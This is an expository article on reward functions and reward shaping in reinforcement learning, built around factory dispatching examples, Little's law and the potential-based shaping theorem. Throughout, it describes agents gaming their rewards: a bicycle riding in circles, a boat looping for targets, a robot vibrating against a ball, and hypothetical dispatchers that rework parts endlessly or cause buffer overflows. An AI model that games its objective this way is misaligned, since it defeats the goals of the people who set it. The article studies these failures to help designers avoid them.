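# Reward shaping and hand-written objectives in reinforcement learning, with examples from manufacturing control

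## Rewards in reinforcement learning and the indicators a factory is run by

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After its actions, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. In most applications, an engineer writes the formula for the reward, called the reward function, by hand, and it rarely matches the result the engineer wants. It may measure something else that is easier to count. It may also include extra rewards added only to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. The agent learns whatever behaviour produces the most reward under the formula, even if nobody wanted that behaviour.

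Factories are a good place to study this mismatch because they already measure their results, and many researchers have trained agents to improve the measured results. Most of that work concerns dispatching, the real-time choice of which job a machine or transporter handles next.

### A dispatching agent as a Markov decision process

Whenever a machine becomes free, a foreman or a program chooses which of the waiting jobs to run next. For a reinforcement-learning agent to make that choice, a designer first describes the shop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions made one after another.

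The state is the description of the shop at the moment of decision. Rinciog and Meyer (2021), in *Towards Standardising Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Production Scheduling Problems*, write out a complete state for a job shop, a workshop where each job follows its own fixed route through the machines. Four matrices, each with a row for every job, record the type of machine each operation needs, its remaining processing time, its location, and whether it is being processed or waiting. The state also includes the clock time and the number of the machine asking for work. A state is "Markov" if it holds everything about the past that affects the future. Most designers show the agent only part of the state, or summaries such as the work remaining in each queue. Rinciog and Meyer's state contains no due dates because the goal in their example is to finish the whole batch early. An agent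 rewarded for punctuality would need due dates to tell urgent jobs from those that can wait.

Some agents choose a job directly as their action. Others choose a priority rule from a short list, and the rule selects the job. Two common rules are to take the job with the shortest processing time (SPT) or the one with the earliest due date (EDD).

Once the agent has acted, the shop moves to a new state, partly by chance if machines break down or processing times vary, and the agent receives its reward. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. What training tries to maximise is the expected return, where the return from step $t$ onwards is

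$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and by about 0.00003 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the task has a natural end, such as the last job of a batch, the run up to that point is called an episode, and the sum of discounted rewards stops there.

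*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes the reward function, which scores single steps, from a performance metric, which scores a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. In reinforcement learning the metric is the return, which is calculated from the step rewards and nothing else about the factory. A designer who chooses the step rewards therefore also ranks every possible policy, perhaps without checking that ranking. A perfect learning algorithm will find the highest-ranked policy, but it can't correct a wrong ranking.

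### From the intended objective to the learned behaviour

Four things are easy to run together here, and most of the trouble with hand-written rewards comes from doing so.

The intended objective is what the factory's managers want, such as delivering orders on the promised day at a profit. It may never have been written as a formula. A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a measurement they use to judge the factory's results, such as the share of last month's orders that left on time. The training reward is the number the agent receives while it learns, such as minus one for every hour a job is late. The learned behaviour is what the policy does when it runs.

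Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use a similar division for machine learning in general. Their "ideal specification" is the task the designer has in mind, the "design specification" is the proxy the designer writes down, and the "revealed specification" is what the system actually does. For example, a designer may want a robot to carry a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything, and write a formula that favours distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. The robot's behaviour, which may match neither, is the revealed specification. A factory needs one more level, because its KPIs are already proxies before anyone writes a reward. For example, an order delivered one hour late lowers the share of orders delivered on time as much as one delivered three weeks late.

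Distinguishing the levels also helps diagnose why a trained agent dispatches badly. If its return is lower than a simple priority rule's, training has failed to find a good policy, and the reward may be sound. If its return is high but deliveries are still late, the reward is at fault, and the agent may be reward hacking, which means raising the training reward while lowering performance on the intended objective.

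### The indicators and Little's law

Each job $j$ enters the shop at its release time $r_j$, leaves at its completion time $C_j$, and has a due date $d_j$. The indicator definitions below follow Rinciog and Meyer, except for the last one.

| Indicator | Definition |
|---|---|
| Makespan | The latest completion time in the schedule, $\max_j C_j$ |
| Flow time | $C_j - r_j$, the time from release to completion |
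| Tardiness | $\max(0,\ C_j - d_j)$, the time past the due date, zero for a punctual job |
| Throughput | Number of jobs finished by time $t$, divided by $t$ |
| Utilisation | A machine's working time divided by the time available |
| Work in progress (WIP) | Number of jobs released and not yet finished |

Makespan, the time until the last job is finished, makes sense for a fixed batch. When orders keep arriving, there is no last job, so throughput has to be used instead. Rinciog and Meyer suggest that measures of timeliness are perhaps the most relevant for manufacturing companies. Yet makespan was the most common goal in the 37 publications they reviewed, which date from 1998 to 2020, and was used in 18 of them.

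Rinciog and Meyer's exact expression for utilisation adds an operation's processing time only once the operation has finished. Four hours into its first job, a six-hour one, a machine that has never stopped would show a utilisation of zero. This hardly matters over a month, but a reward computed from the expression after every decision would give the agent an odd signal.

Three of the indicators are tied together. Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little, states that

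$$L = \lambda W,$$

where $L$ is the average number of items in a system, $\lambda$ the average rate at which they arrive and $W$ the average time each one stays. In a factory where every job that enters also leaves, this becomes average WIP = throughput × average flow time. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a semiconductor plant that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress on average. The average wafer must then spend 45 days in the plant, and nobody has to follow a single wafer to find that out.

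The proof is short when the shop is empty at the start and end of the period observed. Plot the number of jobs in the shop against time, and let $A$ be the area under the curve over a period $T$ in which $N$ jobs pass through. Average WIP is $A/T$ and throughput is $N/T$. Average flow time is $A/N$, because each job adds one hour to the area for every hour it stays. Throughput multiplied by average flow time therefore equals average WIP. Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, notes that the proof does not use the order of service, so the law holds under any dispatching policy, including a trained one.

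If the order book fixes throughput, Little's law makes average WIP and average flow time proportional, so a reward for reducing both counts one improvement twice. Little observes that some managers want high throughput, others short waits and others low inventory, and that the law relates these measures but does not resolve the trade-off between them.

For a plant that never empties, Little and Graves require that WIP be about the same size at the start and end of the period and that the jobs in it not be getting older on average. They imagine a shop that keeps 100 dolls in stock and sells two a week, which suggests an average stay of 50 weeks. But customers avoid dolls with mauve hats, so these pile up while the others sell in less than 50 weeks. Similarly, if a dispatching policy kept passing over the same awkward jobs, the flow times of finished jobs would look fine while the neglected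 jobs grew older in the queue.

### Three jobs on one machine

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of indicator. One machine has three jobs, all ready at hour 0. Job A takes 2 hours, B takes 4 and C takes 6. C is due at hour 6, and A and B are due at hour 12. The machine never pauses between jobs. These are all the possible orders, with totals in hours:

| Order | Total flow time | Total tardiness | Average WIP | Makespan | Utilisation |
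|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 20 | 6 | 1.67 | 12 | 100% |
| A-C-B | 22 | 2 | 1.83 | 12 | 100% |
| B-A-C | 22 | 6 | 1.83 | 12 | 100% |
| B-C-A | 26 | 4 | 2.17 | 12 | 100% |
| C-A-B | 26 | 0 | 2.17 | 12 | 100% |
| C-B-A | 28 | 0 | 2.33 | 12 | 100% |

In the order A-B-C, the jobs finish at hours 2, 6 and 12. Total flow time is 20 hours, the lowest possible, but C is six hours late. In the order C-B-A, they finish at hours 6, 10 and 12. Every job is on time, but total flow time is 28 hours, the highest possible. The two orders therefore rank oppositely on flow time and lateness. Little's law holds in every row. In the first, throughput is 3 jobs in 12 hours, or 0.25 an hour, and multiplying this by the average flow time of 6.67 hours gives an average of 1.67 jobs in progress.

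Makespan and utilisation are the same throughout. An agent that received either figure as its reward at the end would get the same return whatever it did, and would have nothing to learn from. (With several machines the order of jobs does affect the makespan, so the reward is not always this empty.)

Tardiness alone is also incomplete, because it does not distinguish C-A-B from C-B-A, although C-A-B saves two hours of flow time and makes no job late. A-C-B, with 22 hours of total flow time and 2 hours of tardiness, is a compromise that ranks first on neither indicator. Whether saving four hours of total flow time compared with C-A-B justifies making C two hours late depends on the customer for C and on the cost of keeping jobs in the shop, neither of which appears in the table.

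Even a slight change in an indicator's definition can reverse which order scores better. Tardiness counts early jobs as zero. If the designer instead adds up lateness, $C_j - d_j$, early jobs offset late ones. A-B-C then scores −10 and C-B-A scores −2, so the order with the late delivery looks better. Throughput also depends on when it is measured. Over the full twelve hours it is the same for every order, but at hour 6 A-B-C has finished two jobs and C-B-A only one.

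### Why designers write the reward by hand

When a factory's KPI is used directly as the reward, the agent can receive it long after the decisions that affected it, which makes it hard to learn which ones mattered. In the example, an agent that runs the order A-B-C receives −6 at hour 12 and has to work out which choice caused the penalty. A person can calculate by hand that starting with A delayed C by two hours and taking B next delayed it by four more. In Little and Graves's semiconductor plant, a wafer goes through hundreds of process steps over about 45 days. By the time it turns out to be late, the agent may have made a great many decisions about that wafer and the others that competed with it for machines, and the late delivery alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

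*Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two roles for the reward function, guiding the agent during training and defining correct behaviour. Sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end of a task or on rare events, are easy to specify, but learning from them can be unacceptably slow when the task is long. Rudner and Toner also list objectives that take time or many sequential decisions to achieve as hard for machine-learning systems to learn, even when the objectives are simple.

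Designers therefore look for a reward that arrives sooner than the target measure. Rinciog and Meyer found that the reward in production scheduling is most often proportional to the target or to a quantity that correlates strongly with it, as average utilisation does with makespan. Three of the works they cite used a reward further from the target. The goal was makespan, but the agent received more reward the shorter the queue at the current machine. Designs also differ in whether the agent receives its reward at every decision, at the end, or somewhere in between, and Rinciog and Meyer found no generally accepted scheme. The reward has to both guide training and define correct behaviour. A short queue may well be a useful guide, but it is a doubtful definition of correct behaviour, because a dispatcher can keep one queue short by letting another grow.

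### What researchers reward, and how they test it

The largest recent count of such choices comes from 2026. Mayerhoff and Schmidt, in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control*, reviewed 196 peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and 2024, each with a concrete case in production planning or control. Dispatching dominates, with 103 applications that use a single agent and 55 that use several. (The review counts agents and formulations, so its totals can exceed the number of papers.)

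Makespan is again the most common target. It is the sole objective in 59 formulations and one of several in another 33. Tardiness follows, with 49 case studies. Utilisation appears 19 times and, like WIP, is mostly used alongside other terms. Mayerhoff and Schmidt attribute makespan's popularity to its clean mathematical structure and its fit with standard benchmark problems. These are better reasons for a researcher than for a plant manager. According to the review, makespan can underrepresent the spread of flow times and the effect of random delays.

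Of the 93 approaches with more than one objective, 81% combine them mainly by a weighted sum. None of the studies learned its reward from repeated human feedback or inferred it from the behaviour of experienced planners. Instead, people who know the process write the formula. According to Mayerhoff and Schmidt, they deliberately keep it narrow because a narrow reward is easier to train on and interpret. But this leaves the trade-offs implicit, and they may no longer suit the plant when the product mix changes or a disruption occurs. Many studies also mix terms that express a preference, such as how much WIP is acceptable for more throughput, with terms that only help the agent learn, and do not report the two separately, so readers cannot tell which parts of the reward reflect the factory's goals.

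About 87% of the studies used simulation with synthetic data, about 10% used simulation with real industrial data, and only about 3% connected a trained policy to a physical testbed. Most compare the agent with simple priority rules. One study reports 4–12% less tardiness than the earliest-due-date and shortest-processing-time rules, and others report throughput 13.9–21% above first-in-first-out and similar rules. Mayerhoff and Schmidt list these gains without adjusting for differences between shops, so they are poor evidence for ranking one reward above another. The simulators also tend to leave out noise, missing data and execution delays, so a strong result may partly reflect a good fit to the simulator.

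No case in the review reports an agent in sustained, autonomous, closed-loop control of a live production system. The review covers journal and conference papers published through 2024, so it would miss later work and any company that runs such an agent without publishing. Still, the published evidence for these rewards comes almost entirely from KPIs computed in simulation.

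## How an added bonus changes which behaviour is best

When the reward for the real goal comes too rarely to learn from, a designer can add a second reward for something that happens more often along the way. The best-known case of such a bonus going wrong involves a simulated bicycle.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, describes agents that learned to balance with a punishment for falling over as their only signal. They fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds, and in one run none of the first 151 rides got further than seven metres. An agent that falls so soon will hardly ever reach a distant goal by accident,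 so a reward for getting closer to it looks helpful.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent drove "in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the ...". Randløv and Alstrøm explained that the reward function rewarded the circling and that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle.

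Retellings tend to leave out the second reason and change the geometry. The online collection *Examples of AI’s behaving badly* calls the circles "tiny", although a circle with a radius of 20 metres is 126 metres around. Other versions put the circles around the goal. The omission matters more than the wrong size, because a rider on a stable circle also avoids falling, so the bonus may not explain all of the behaviour.

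The bonus rewarded circling because the agent gained points for approaching the goal but lost none for moving away. Suppose it earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer during one part of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the rest, so each lap earns 40 points. Riding straight to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points once, while 26 laps earn 1,040. If the agent also lost a point for every metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

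### When a loop is worth more than finishing

The same thing can happen wherever an agent can return to a state it has already been in and collect a net bonus on the way. Suppose that such a cycle takes $L$ steps and that one pass through it is worth

$$c = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{L-1} r_L.$$

After one pass, the agent is back where it began with the same prospects, only $L$ steps later. The value $V$ of repeating the cycle forever therefore satisfies $V = c + \gamma^L V$, which gives

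$$V = \frac{c}{1-\gamma^L}.$$

Let $F$ be the return from heading for the goal at once. Looping forever is better than finishing when $V > F$, which is the same as

$$c > (1-\gamma^L)\,F.$$

The right-hand side is the value lost by delaying the finish by $L$ steps, so looping is better when one pass yields more reward than this loss. An agent could also go round $k$ times and then finish, but its return would be $(1-\gamma^{kL})V + \gamma^{kL}F$, a weighted average of $V$ and $F$, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The best policy is therefore either to finish at once or never to finish, and a small increase in the bonus can switch it from one to the other.

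For a cycle of ten steps and a return of 100 from finishing, these are the break-even values:

| Discount factor | Value of one pass above which looping wins |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 |

A designer who wants distant rewards to count needs a discount factor close to 1, but this also makes the agent most likely to prefer repeating a loop for small bonuses over finishing the task. Without discounting, repeating a loop with any positive $c$ eventually earns more than any finishing reward.

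Klassen's slides include an example with no discounting. An agent moves left or right along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of -1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right that stays within the row. A step right and a step left then earn 1 in total, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the loop is worth about 51 from the left end, against about 103 for going straight to the goal. The loop is worth more only when the discount factor exceeds about 0.995. Whether the bonus changes the best behaviour can therefore depend on the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

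In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested a loop of this kind on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and received a reward only at the goal in the bottom right. One version also received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. The discount factor was 0.99, and an episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the bonus got worse with time, as it learned the loop and stopped heading for the goal.

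Alternating between right and left earns 1 every two steps, for a total of about 50. Pushing right against the right-hand wall may earn more, because the bonus depends on the chosen action and not on where the agent ends up. If the agent stays in place when it does this, it collects 1 on every step, for a total of 100, and finishing is better only if the goal reward is above 99.

The advice to move right or down was sound in itself. When Harutyunyan and colleagues gave it to another agent in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, that agent learned much faster than one with no bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) had already traced well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lack this form. A cyclic bonus can also prevent learning altogether. In a 2026 experiment, no agent given one learned its task.

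*Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot stayed next to the ball and "vibrated", touching it as often as possible. This account comes from a personal communication to Stuart Russell and includes no measurements, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it occurs. OpenAI reported a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. Its agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, without needing to finish the race. The problem here came from the game's own score rather than an added bonus, because OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

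### A constructed case: rework that pays better than shipping

Factories also have loops, because parts that fail inspection go back for rework. In this hypothetical example, a part has reached the inspection bench at the end of its route. The dispatching agent can ship it, which takes one step, earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent can also send the part to rework, whatever its condition. Rework takes three steps, two for operations and one for inspection, and returns the part to the bench.

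To encourage steady work, the designer also pays a bonus $b$ for every completed operation. Inspection pays nothing, and rework has no cost or limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one pass through rework is worth $b + 0.99b = 1.99b$, and the value of endless rework is

$$V = \frac{1.99\,b}{1-0.99^3} \approx 67\,b.$$

This exceeds 10 when $b$ is greater than about 0.149. With a bonus of 0.2, a part with five operations on its normal route earns at most 1 from the bonuses, a tenth of the shipping reward. Endless rework is worth 13.4, so the best policy never ships the part. With a discount factor of 0.999, a bonus of just over 0.015 would have the same effect.

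The result depends heavily on what happens after shipping. Suppose the episode continues with another part always waiting, and each part takes five one-step operations, one inspection step and one shipping step. For a very patient agent, the best behaviour is the one with the highest average reward per step. Normal production yields $5b + 10$ every seven steps, while rework yields $2b$ every three. Since $(5b+10)/7$ is greater than $2b/3$ for any positive $b$, the same bonus no longer makes rework the better choice.

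The rework loop comes back if rework operations are quicker than ordinary ones. When each ordinary operation takes four steps, a new part needs 22 steps from start to shipping, and rework is the better choice once $b$ exceeds about 1.03. An engineer could therefore test the reward in a shop with equal processing times, see nothing wrong, and then encounter the loop in a shop with short rework operations.

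### Rewards and charges on every step

A fixed reward on every step, whatever the agent does, looks neutral. It is neutral if every episode has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every return. Over $T$ steps, a reward of $p$ per step adds

$$p\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Once the agent can influence $T$, the fixed reward becomes a reason to prolong the episode or cut it short.

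Suppose a dispatcher receives a reward of 1 for every hour without a breakdown and 20 when the last job of a batch ships. It could finish in 10 hours, but a simulated episode can last up to 100. Without discounting, finishing promptly earns 30, while holding back the last job until time runs out earns 100. Delaying still earns more with a discount factor of 0.99, at about 63 compared with 28.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested their agents on cart-pole, a standard problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They added a bonus of 0.1 for pushing towards the side on which the pole was leaning. This did less harm than the bonus on the grid, because an agent that keeps collecting it also keeps the episode going, which is what the designer wants in this task. But a policy that holds the pole perfectly upright, which is optimal in the original task, earns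 none of the bonus, so a policy that lets the pole wobble now scores higher.

A negative reward per step has the opposite effect. Designers often use one to encourage speed, and this works well when an episode can end only at the goal. In one such grid world that Klassen describes, a reward of −1 per step favours short routes. The penalty causes problems when failure can also end the episode.

Suppose a dispatching agent receives a penalty of 1 per hour for each late job, in a simulator that stops if a buffer overflows. Three jobs are late and will stay late for the 40 hours it takes to clear the backlog, which gives a total penalty of 120. If the agent can make a buffer overflow in two hours, the total is only 6, so the best policy under this reward is to cause an overflow. Adding a penalty of more than 114 for an overflow would make clearing the backlog the better choice here, but a longer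 backlog would need a larger penalty. The designer could also let the simulation continue after an overflow, so that the late jobs keep adding to the penalty.

### Bonuses that pay only once

Rewarding each operation only the first time a part completes it would remove the rework loop. In CoastRunners, the boat would have had nothing to collect on its second circle if the targets had never reappeared. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone adds at most its own value to the return, however often the agent passes that milestone.

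This works only if the state records which milestones the agent has already reached. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to the agent would give different rewards. Ng and colleagues used a grid world in which the agent must pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and Klassen notes that they enlarged the state to track which flags the agent had collected.

A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can still change which route is best. Suppose a part can reach shipping in 10 steps on a direct route, or in 14 steps on a route that passes an intermediate quality check at step 5. Shipping gives a reward of 100, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The direct route is then worth $100 \times 0.99^9 \approx 91.4$, and the longer one $100 \times 0.99^{13} \approx 87.8$. A designer who has seen most good parts pass the check adds a one-time bonus $m$ for reaching it. Discounted to the start,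 this bonus is worth $0.99^4 m$, or about $0.96m$, so the longer route is better once $m$ exceeds about 3.7. Every part still ships, but each takes four more steps than it needs to, which could be harder to notice than a part going round in rework forever.

Putting the milestone on every route doesn't fully solve the problem, because discounting still favours plans that reach it early. Suppose one plan reaches the milestone at step 2 and ships at step 12, while another reaches it at step 8 and ships at step 10. The slower plan has the higher return if the milestone reward is more than about 31. Without discounting, a milestone that every plan passes adds the same amount to each return, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

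A one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best if it is paid once per job rather than once in total, as is usual in a factory. Suppose the agent earns 1 for starting an order, which takes one step, and 3 for completing it, which takes four more. Completing every order it starts earns 4 in five steps, or 0.8 per step, while starting a new order at every step earns 1 per step. If new orders arrive fast enough, an agent that discounts future reward only slightly does best by starting every order and finishing none, so work in progress grows by one job per step.

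## Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

If the bicycle agent had lost as much for moving away from the goal as it gained for approaching it, riding in circles would have earned nothing extra. In 1999, Ng and colleagues generalised this remedy to a form of extra reward that a designer can add to any task without changing which policies are best. They also showed that any other form can change the best policies in some tasks.

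### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to the goal. On each move from $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent receives the original reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

So the agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem states that the optimal policies with $F$ are exactly the optimal policies without it. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, so even a badly chosen one is safe in this sense. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result back to work by Porteus in 1975.)

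To prove it, add up the extra rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state in the middle of the path appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the task goes on forever and $\gamma<1$, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer has to remove this term by setting the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Chance events such as breakdowns don't change this, because the sum is the same on every path from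 $s_0$.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares such rewards to conservative vector fields in physics, of which gravity is a familiar example. The potential energy a hiker gains depends on the heights at the start and end of the walk, not on the route.

Without discounting, a loop earns no extra reward, but with discounting, a loop of $L$ steps from $s$ back to $s$ earns an extra $-(1-\gamma^L)\Phi(s)$, which is positive if the potential $\Phi(s)$ is negative. For example, if $\Phi(s)=-10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that stays in $s$ receives an extra $0.9\times(-10)+10=1$ on every step, for a discounted total of 10 if it stays forever. Moving to a final state with potential zero earns the same extra 10 at once, so waiting gains nothing. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop may collect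 positive extra rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

The same argument applies to single decisions. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the action value, be the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. Every path from $s$ gains $-\Phi(s)$ in total, so the action value with the extra reward is

$$Q'^{\,\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them don't change. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not just the best one. A policy whose return is 5 below the optimum without shaping is still 5 below it with shaping, so an agent that stops training a little short of the optimum under the shaped reward is just as close to it under the original reward.

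### Four positions with numbers

This example reuses Klassen's row of four positions, where each move earns $-1$ except the move from position 4 into the goal, which earns 100. This time $\gamma=0.9$, and the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, with 0 at the goal. Moving from position 2 to position 3 adds $0.9\times6-3=2.4$ to the reward, and moving back subtracts 3.3. The table gives the value of each action when the agent heads for the goal afterwards.

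| Position | Potential | Right, original | Left, original | Right, shaped | Left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.19 | – | 70.19 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 79.10 | 62.17 | 76.10 | 59.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 89.00 | 70.19 | 83.00 | 64.19 |
| 4 | 9 | 100.00 | 79.10 | 91.00 | 70.10 |

In every row, the extra rewards lower the value of both actions by exactly the potential of that position, so going right from position 3 is still better by 18.81. On the way from position 1 to the goal, the extra rewards are 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and −9. Discounted to the start, they add up to zero, so the −9 cancels the earlier rewards rather than punishing the agent for finishing.

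The potentials give the agent earlier feedback. Under the original reward, the first move to the right earns −1, the same as a move to the left. With shaping, moving right from position 2 earns 1.4 and moving left earns −4.

The best possible potential is the optimal value of each state, here 70.19, 79.10, 89 and 100. Every move to the right then yields 0, and moving left from position 4 yields −20.9, so an agent that looks one step ahead can pick the best move in every state. Parr (2024) notes in *Shaping* that with this potential, value iteration, a method that recalculates each state's value from its neighbours' until nothing changes, finishes in one pass. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, but the values suggest aiming for a rough estimate of the return still to come.

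Ng and colleagues built their potentials this way. In a grid world where each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 (and otherwise in a random one), they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Their grid with flags has five targets, counting the goal. If a direct trip to the goal takes about $t$ steps and the agent has reached $n$ targets, the potential is

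$$\Phi = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t.$$

With $t=40$, each flag raises the potential by 8. A scheduler could use the negative of the estimated time remaining as its potential, and some step-by-step rewards for makespan have this structure.

### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that if $F$ does not come from a potential, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no policy that is optimal with $F$ is optimal without it.

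A small example shows why. Suppose an agent can move from a state $s_1$ to an end state $e$, after which it receives nothing more, either directly or through $s_2$. The direct move earns the bonus $F(s_1,e)$, and the detour earns $F(s_1,s_2)+\gamma F(s_2,e)$. If these were equal for every choice of $s_1$ and $s_2$, the potential $\Phi(s)=-F(s,e)$ would produce $F$. So if $F$ has no potential, the two totals must differ for some pair of states, say by $\Delta$. Suppose a task has only these two routes from $s_1$, and its original reward is $\Delta/2$ for choosing the route with the smaller bonus and zero otherwise. That route is better by $\Delta/2$ under the original reward, but worse by $\Delta/2$ once the bonus is added.

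The task in this argument is designed to fit the bonus. A factory has one shop with its own routes and processing times, so the converse doesn't show that a given bonus does harm there. The bonus of 3 for every move to the right in Klassen's row doesn't come from a potential, yet it leaves the best policy unchanged with a discount factor of 0.99, though not with 0.999. Ng and colleagues limit the claim in their abstract, writing that other transformations may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

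*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one particular task, a larger set than the potential-based changes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a simple example for tasks that go on forever. If the expected bonus is the same for every action in every state, it can't affect any choice. A bonus of 5 points to a dispatcher whenever a new order arrived would meet this condition, provided that the dispatcher's decisions had no influence on the arrivals. Checking such a condition requires the transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning agent usually doesn't have, whereas potential-based bonuses need no such check.

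The shaping reward must include the discount factor, as in $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out and use $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. This gives the agent an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ on every step, which rewards it for being in states with high potential. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a potential of 200, the extra reward is 2 points per step for as long as the agent stays at that potential. Whether this matters depends on the task.

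### Where an episode ends

The potential of the final state is easy to get wrong. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and the other with no reward. The good ending has a potential of 10, the worthless one has a potential of 1,000, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the good ending is worth $100+10\gamma$ and the worthless one $1000\gamma$. The agent prefers the worthless one whenever $\gamma$ is greater than $10/99$, or about 0.1, and practically every discount factor in use is higher than that.

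This is consistent with the theorem. In a version of the task that never stops, an agent that reaches the ending $g$ at step $N$ stays there and receives $(\gamma-1)\Phi(g)$ on every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is $-\gamma^N\Phi(g)$, which cancels the leftover term. Most programs stop the episode at $g$, so the agent never receives them.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last step. That only moves the problem back one step, because the total extra reward becomes $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})-\Phi(s_0)$ and the agent can choose the second-to-last state. Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves the problem. Without discounting, any other number also works, as long as it is the same for all final states. With discounting, a shared potential $C$ leaves $\gamma^N C$ in the return, so a positive $C$ rewards the agent for finishing early.

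The rule also covers runs that a simulator cuts off. Suppose the potential is the number of operations completed so far, and a simulated shift stops after eight hours. If the program uses the ordinary potential at the cut-off, the agent has a reason to complete as many operations as possible by then, including operations on jobs nobody needs. If the program sets the potential to zero at the cut-off instead, an agent that has completed 40 operations loses 40 points on its last step. The state where the run stopped can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue past it.

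The same reasoning shows how to neutralise a fixed reward per step, such as the 1 point an hour that made the dispatcher in the last section hold back its final job. A constant reward of $p$ comes from a constant potential of $-p/(1-\gamma)$. The potential must rise to zero when the episode ends, so the reward on the last step must be $p/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $p$. With $p=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this final reward is 100, which makes up for the hourly points the agent loses by stopping. The hourly and final rewards then add the same discounted total whether the agent finishes after 10 hours or 100.

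When several agents learn at once, as in many dispatching systems, there may be no single best policy to preserve. Researchers ask instead whether shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proved that it does, even if each agent has a different potential, and also proved the converse. The paper required a potential of zero at the end without explaining why. Grześ shows why with a two-agent game whose endings give rewards of 10, 9 or −10. If the −10 ending has a large enough potential, the game gains a new equilibrium in which both agents go there.

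### Potentials for actions, and potentials that change

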